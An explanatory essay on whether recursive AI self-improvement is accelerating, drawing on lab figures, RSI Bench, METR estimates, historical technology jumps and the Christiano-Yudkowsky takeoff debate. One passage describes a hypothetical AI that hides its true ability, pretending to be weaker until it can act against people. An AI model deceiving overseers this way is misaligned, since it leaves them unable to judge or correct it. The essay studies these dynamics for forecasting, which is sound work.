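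The estimate could be too low because AI was already helping with research before October 2025. A loop that had just crossed the threshold would also go through a doubling before getting even faster, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish that loop from one that is about to level off.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Work that Claude led still involved human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic also says that the speed-up its models achieve on one training-code task has risen from about 3 times to 52 times. But in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported finding no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress.

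METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Surveys of staff produce the largest numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken at face value, this doubling would put the loop above the September paper's threshold if the new model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

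METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging such effects on themselves.

Individual gains also translate into smaller gains in the final result. If the polls were right, a twelvefold gain for each employee would have coincided with only a twofold gain in the company's progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Outside the laboratories, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

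The feedback in the research loop depends on how much better the next model is, so even a count of releases would not measure it. A laboratory could write eight times as much code while finding only slightly more ways to improve its models.

Cunningham and colleagues report a more direct measurement of research judgement, in which Anthropic compared AI systems' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is also a company's own figure, but it measures skill at choosing what to try next, a part of research that faster programming doesn't replace.

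OpenAI has published an index of self-improvement ability, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. 虎嗅网's Chinese-language overview *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't released the full set of tasks or their weights. The score doesn't mean that the model is 58% of the way to improving itself.

### Tests of self-improvement

Scale AI published a more open test in December 2026, described in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026). About 60 AI researchers wrote its 45 tasks, which include choosing training data, designing models and making them cheaper to run. An AI agent starts with a working solution and tries to improve it. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between that solution and a perfect result. If the original solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71%.

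The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. The scores probably understate the models' ability, because a perfect result may be impossible on some tasks. But the poor pretraining results are informative, because a better pretraining method could improve every later stage of a model's development.

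These results are compatible with METR's. People at Anthropic told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, and an assistant can be very useful without being able to complete a project alone. RSI Bench measures the independent work that a more automated loop would need.

A direct test of the loop would check whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. A system called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself, according to 虎嗅网. The later versions also did better on new tasks. But nobody has shown that they were better at improving another version, and a system could make seven successive improvements without becoming more skilled at making them.

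Wen's (2026) review of the wider research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, is slightly more positive. In limited settings, systems have improved the way they produce later improvements, but Wen finds no study that establishes reliable acceleration.

### Two readings of the same data

thezvi reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The post quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and coming close to full automation by the end of that year. On this view, the lack of visible bottlenecks matters more than the size of today's speed-up. METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, so forecasters who relied on public evidence had been too cautious.

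On the more sceptical reading, automating research would not necessarily accelerate it. Even if Claude did all of Anthropic's research, the outcome would still depend on *r*, which the September paper puts at almost exactly the threshold, and on whether experiments ran short of compute. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. The autonomous systems in RSI Bench are weakest at some of the work that matters most.

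The sceptics have the better argument about the loop's current strength, since every estimate that separates feedback from other causes is below 1. Their case is weaker for a year from now, because the feedback seems to be strengthening and the gap between 0.56 and 1 is small compared with the uncertainty in *r*. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic is already a considerable part of the way to such an increase.

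### What would show that the loop had crossed the threshold

Most of the published measures don't have a value that marks the threshold. The table shows what each would look like beyond it.

| Measure | Beyond the threshold | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per index point | More than about 15%, if *r* is 1 | Staff have to judge their own productivity |
| Growth of a capability index | Keeps accelerating with staff and compute held constant | Laboratories keep adding both |
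| Share of research led by AI | No particular level | Full automation with low returns still slows down |
| Code merged per engineer | No particular level | More code needn't mean more discoveries |
| Repeated self-improvement | Later rounds bring larger percentage gains for the same compute | Small tasks may have more room for improvement than frontier models |

The second row comes closest to Fermi's method of keeping the control rod fixed and watching the trace. No competitive laboratory will stop hiring and buying chips for long enough to run this experiment at full scale, but it could run a small version by giving one research group a fixed budget and successive generations of AI.

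The laboratories could also publish much better data. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find no systematic reporting on how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or on how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar figures, as well as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and a breakdown of research spending. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds the share of an improvement that carries over into the next system, which automation figures don't measure. An AI might make hundreds of useful changes to the software around today's model, but if the next model needs none of them, they contribute little to the loop.

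## How the mechanisms combine and how to tell them apart

A burst of progress can involve more than one mechanism. An overhang may start a feedback cycle, a cascade may supply a missing link in a cycle, and a cycle may use up an overhang within months. These combinations are hard to recognize because different mechanisms can produce very similar capability curves.

### How one mechanism sets off another

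Extra resources can strengthen a weak feedback cycle. In Yudkowsky's example of a resource bonanza, an AI speeds up at once when its compute grows 10,000-fold. Each later improvement to its code would also apply to 10,000 times as much compute, so he thought it would probably lead to more improvements than it would have before. He compared this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. The uranium itself behaves the same way, but each neutron passes through more of it and is more likely to split another nucleus.

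Suppose that on the old hardware each improvement leads to 0.8 others on average, so the average chain contains five improvements. If the extra compute raises that rate to 1.2, the expected length of a chain becomes infinite. The tenth round of follow-ups then contains about six improvements for each initial one, compared with about 0.1 on the old hardware.

The growth equation from economics predicts a less dramatic effect, because extra compute makes research faster but leaves the growth exponent *p* unchanged. A process with a *p* of 0.8 whose first doubling takes a year needs 242 months for its first ten doublings. If extra compute makes it ten times as fast, those doublings take 24 months, which is a thousandfold improvement in two years, but the next ten take eight years. An overhang can therefore make a process whose growth is slowing look like a runaway one for a while. Yudkowsky's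 effect occurs only if the extra compute increases the number of follow-ups as well as the speed at which they arrive.

A cascade can complete a feedback cycle. Before anyone had built a working steam engine, digging more coal did nothing to drain the mines. In the eighteenth century, miners began burning coal in steam engines that pumped water out of the mines, which let them reach more coal.

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI to reach a similar point, and to change sharply, when it could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. An AI that could only rewrite its own code would still depend on people for its theory. He thought a cascade of more primitive improvements might carry AI to that point. One reader replied that if an AI had to become that capable first, people might have years or even decades of warning.

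The feedback loop at today's laboratories seems to be closing gradually, as AI does a growing share of the research. But by Amdahl's law, even a steady rise in that share can make research speed up sharply late in the process if AI does its part of the work far faster than people.

A cycle can also use up an overhang and then slow down. Suppose a program starts with 1% of the compute within its reach and doubles its share every month. It will have all of that compute in less than seven months, and after that its compute will grow only as fast as people build new machines. The size of the burst depends on the overhang, and its speed on the cycle. Someone who measured the program once a year would see a single hundredfold jump and might not suspect that feedback was involved.

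### What each mechanism looks like in data

Suppose a measure of AI normally doubles every year. The table compares that baseline with three alternatives. An overhang causes a single tenfold jump during the third year, on top of ordinary growth. A cascade makes the measure quadruple in the third year and again in the fourth. The feedback cycle has a *p* of 1.2, and its first doubling takes 12 months.

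| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overhang | 1 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Cascade | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| Feedback cycle | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 12 | 38 | 183 |

After four years, the feedback cycle has the lowest level of the three departures, but it is the only one still speeding up. It passes the cascade during the fifth year and the overhang about five months after the table ends.

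The mechanisms are easier to tell apart by their yearly growth factors than by their levels. With the overhang, the measure grows by factors of 2, 2, 20, 2 and 2. With the cascade, the factors are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 2. With the cycle, they are 2, 2.2, 2.6, 3.3 and 4.8, so the growth rate keeps rising.

These shapes are only clues to the cause. A company that doubles its research budget for two years could produce the same curve as a cascade, and the effect of a budget that keeps growing faster could look like a feedback cycle. Forecasters therefore also need evidence about the inputs to the process.

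| Mechanism | Growth rate | Other evidence to look for | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Rises briefly, then returns to the old rate | Use of an existing stock rises suddenly | A change in how people score a test |
| Cascade | Stays high for a time, then falls back | Different improvements, each of which depended on an earlier one | A temporary rise in spending |
| Feedback cycle | Keeps rising as the level rises, if *p* is above 1 | The process speeds up when someone adds more of its own output from outside | Investment that grows ever faster |

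A feedback cycle with a *p* of exactly 1 does not change the growth rate. The baseline in the example could therefore come from such a cycle, like a bond whose owner reinvests the interest, or from steady growth in the number of researchers. Only evidence about the inputs can distinguish the two.

### Why early data settle so little

The cycle in the example completes five doublings in about 46 months, against 60 for the baseline. The difference is large, but most of it appears late. After two years the cycle is only 12% ahead, which is about two months of ordinary progress, and nobody can tell the two apart if measurements are accurate only to within 20%. After three years the cycle is 46% ahead, and a careful observer might begin to notice.

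More data would show that growth had sped up but, as Ord warned, could not settle whether it would explode. His paper for Forethought describes how a drag that is almost invisible at first can later bring growth to a halt. One such equation is

dA/dt = A^1.2 − (A^1.2)²/K

The first term alone would produce runaway growth. The second term is a drag on that growth, and *K* determines when it takes over. If *K* is 1,000 and *A* starts at 1, the drag initially reduces growth by 0.1%. After five doublings it reduces growth by only about 6%, which a forecaster could easily miss. Yet *A* never exceeds about 316, little more than three doublings later.

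Ord suggests that forecasters also look at whether the exponent has been rising or falling and how much shorter the generation time could become. These are better guides than a single estimate of *p*. If growth followed the equation above, careful measurements would show *p* drifting downward well before growth stopped.

### When the measure creates the jump

The choice of scale can make steady progress look sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a later debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. On a logarithmic scale the two steps are the same size, so the chart shows a straight line even through the year when society changes.

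The scale can also produce a false singularity. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly, and the figure rises by two percentage points a year. The table expresses this progress as the average number of tasks per failure.

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 17 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
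| 5 | 100% | No limit |

The last column fits the growth equation exactly, with a *p* of 2, and reaches infinity in year 5, even though the process contains no feedback. The system simply stops making mistakes on these tasks that year. Ord compares this to the early mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained a singularity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

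Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the last column. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, at any length. A system could achieve this and still be poor at learning from experience or having new ideas. Even infinite effective compute might leave a system weak at work whose results are hard to score cleanly, because much recent training depends on answers that a computer can check.

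Pass-or-fail scoring can create a jump too. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the system gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 0.08% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds about 1% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 100% always. Accuracy on each step rises in equal amounts, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

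This effect was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities" in language models. In 2022 researchers led by Jason Wei at Google reported that many abilities were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved smoothly on measures that gave partial credit. The tests in use in 2026 still differ in how they score partial success. METR's time horizon depends on whether a system completes each task, while RSI Bench gives credit for closing part of the gap to a perfect result.

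A jump in usefulness can be real even when partial-credit scores rise smoothly. Someone who needs all 20 steps of a task to work gets almost nothing from a system that does each step correctly 80% of the time, so the system becomes useful late and quickly as its accuracy improves. Partial-credit scores are better for forecasting the system's accuracy, but pass-or-fail scores may be better for forecasting its effects.

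The same disagreement arose over GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that no one had been able to tell from perplexity which abilities GPT-3 would have, or at what score a model would go from being a toy to being useful. Both points are correct, and a forecaster would need to know how perplexity relates to useful abilities.

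A system could also deliberately appear to jump in ability. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to harm people but can't yet do so. Its best plan may be to pretend to be less capable until it is ready. Observers would then see slow progress followed by a sudden leap, even if its real ability had grown steadily.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the largest search for historical jumps. It covers 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, including ship sizes, bridge spans and chess programs. The researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new data point represented. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five and was 95 years ahead of the trend.

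The researchers counted a point as a discontinuity if it was at least ten years early and as a large one if it was at least 100 years early. They found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, in 20 of the trends. However, many of those trends were too noisy or sparse to show clearly what people should have expected. The researchers judged that only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

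Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained such a jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share isn't an estimate for technology in general. The researchers describe the study as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), equivalent to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

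The bomb's explosion depends on a chain reaction, which is a feedback cycle inside the weapon. But bombs did not help people design better bombs, so feedback doesn't explain the jump in the historical trend. That jump is closer to an overhang, because atomic nuclei had always contained far more energy than chemical explosives, and physicists learned how to release it only shortly before 1945. The threshold at *k* = 1 also helps explain why no weapon of intermediate strength came first.

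Investment also rose sharply. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Whether nuclear weapons count as a sudden gain also depends on the measure, since they did not clearly deliver more explosive power per dollar.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how adding a missing capability can release progress that has built up elsewhere. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best passenger liner. AI Impacts calculates that this put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of the previous trend. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this did not make ocean crossings faster until one could fly the distance. The Wright brothers' first aircraft, in 1903, was about as fast as a 1909 liner, so if it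 had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957 and put the same measure about 500 years ahead of its trend. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must move very fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. They could have calculated the speed a rocket needed to cross the Atlantic, which was far above the speed of any aircraft, and estimated when rockets would reach it.

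Superconductors look more like a cascade. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known had risen by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. It was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it led others to quickly try similar materials. One of these passed 90 kelvin in 1987, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

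The steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, is harder to classify. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it arrived about 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years, so the acceleration ended well before the curve would have reached infinity.

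None of the ten clearest jumps is an obvious case of feedback. This may be partly because the researchers looked for points far above the trend, and a feedback cycle bends the trend gradually. Their study is therefore better evidence about overhangs and missing pieces than about cycles.

Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. Superconductors, for instance, improved about 14 times as fast after 1987 as before. If the jump had come purely from an overhang, progress should have returned to the old rate. Grace calls the pattern across trends a quick observation that someone should check, but if it holds, a jump is often a sign of more fast progress to come.

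### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

The same signatures would appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. A tenfold overhang would add a step of about 15 points and leave the slope unchanged. A cascade would make the line steeper for a time, and a cycle with *p* above 1 would bend it upward.

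METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This change in slope looks more like a cascade or a feedback cycle than an overhang, though a single jump at Claude Mythos could also explain the scores of the released models.

A weak but accelerating cycle could produce a change of this size. With a *p* of 1.2, the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, or about every 22 points on the index. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make growth about 1.6 times as fast. That is within METR's margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

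A temporary burst fits just as well. In the five-year example, the cascade raised growth from doubling to quadrupling each year, which also doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. Over the next 22 points, a cycle with a *p* of 1.2 would double the slope again, whereas a burst would end and the index would return to its old rate. Even then, forecasters would have to allow for growth in staff and chips.

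### Do weaker systems always come first?

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks progress will be continuous, because a slightly worse version should come before any powerful AI. If the powerful version could transform the economy, the weaker one would already be valuable, and somebody would have built it to make money. He predicts that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

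Christiano applies the same reasoning to feedback. He argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre AI will speed up research somewhat, so the great one will add to an acceleration already under way.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that precursors can exist without having much effect. A system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced very little power. He pointed out that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but those did not fly 80% as well as the final aircraft.

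Christiano responds to some of these examples by saying that he expects jumps mainly in things people haven't been trying hard to improve. He explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans this way, since evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. The blog's account compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales shoot up when it finally adds one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so earlier. AI developers are investing heavily in making their systems useful, so Christiano expects few gains of this kind to remain.

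The historical data partly support him. In the AI Impacts study, trends in individual product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Designers are often mainly trying to improve something other than these features. Chess programs' performance had no jump of ten years or more, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won a major contest in 2012. But Grace notes that two AI trends are not many, and heavy investment can itself produce a jump, as it did with nuclear weapons.

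The pile is also a weaker example than it seems. It gave little power when it was almost critical because its outside source of neutrons was so small that even a thousandfold amplification would still yield little. In AI research the outside source is the work of thousands of people, so even a tenfold amplification would be hard to miss.

This warning comes only if *k* rises slowly, which depends on the other mechanisms. If *k* rises because many laboratories make many small improvements, it will probably pass slowly through the values just below 1, as Christiano expects. If one new method completes a feedback loop, or a developer suddenly gets far more compute, *k* could skip those values. Yudkowsky's position therefore requires an overhang, a cascade or an insight that makes *k* jump, as well as a threshold.

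Astral Codex Ten makes a similar criticism. AI already helps programmers, so Christiano can assume a gradual path from today's tools to much better ones. Yudkowsky has to assume a large gap in which better technology brings almost no extra benefit, followed by an enormous gain. This more specific prediction needs its own evidence. Astral Codex Ten also questions the claim that any AI able to do two-thirds of groundbreaking AI research could do all of it, because junior staff in many laboratories do most of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems.

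World output may be a poor way to test either view. Yudkowsky expects regulation to delay the use of new technology, so a powerful AI might appear before its weaker predecessors had much effect on the economy. Self-driving cars, for example, need official approval however good they are. If he is right, output could stay on its old trend until very late, even if research inside laboratories had been speeding up for years.

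Continuous progress could also be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten article, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The article describes a model by Tom Davidson, a co-author of several of the papers on feedback discussed above, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

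Christiano proposed a better test during the 2021 exchange. At some point, AI would make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. He suggested that the pace might double again after another six months, and then again after three. METR's estimate put Anthropic close to the first doubling in October 2026, though Christiano was describing the whole field. This is the sort of conspicuous precursor he expected, but Yudkowsky had said in advance that people would always be able to find one. The time until the pace doubles again will be better evidence of how strong the feedback is.
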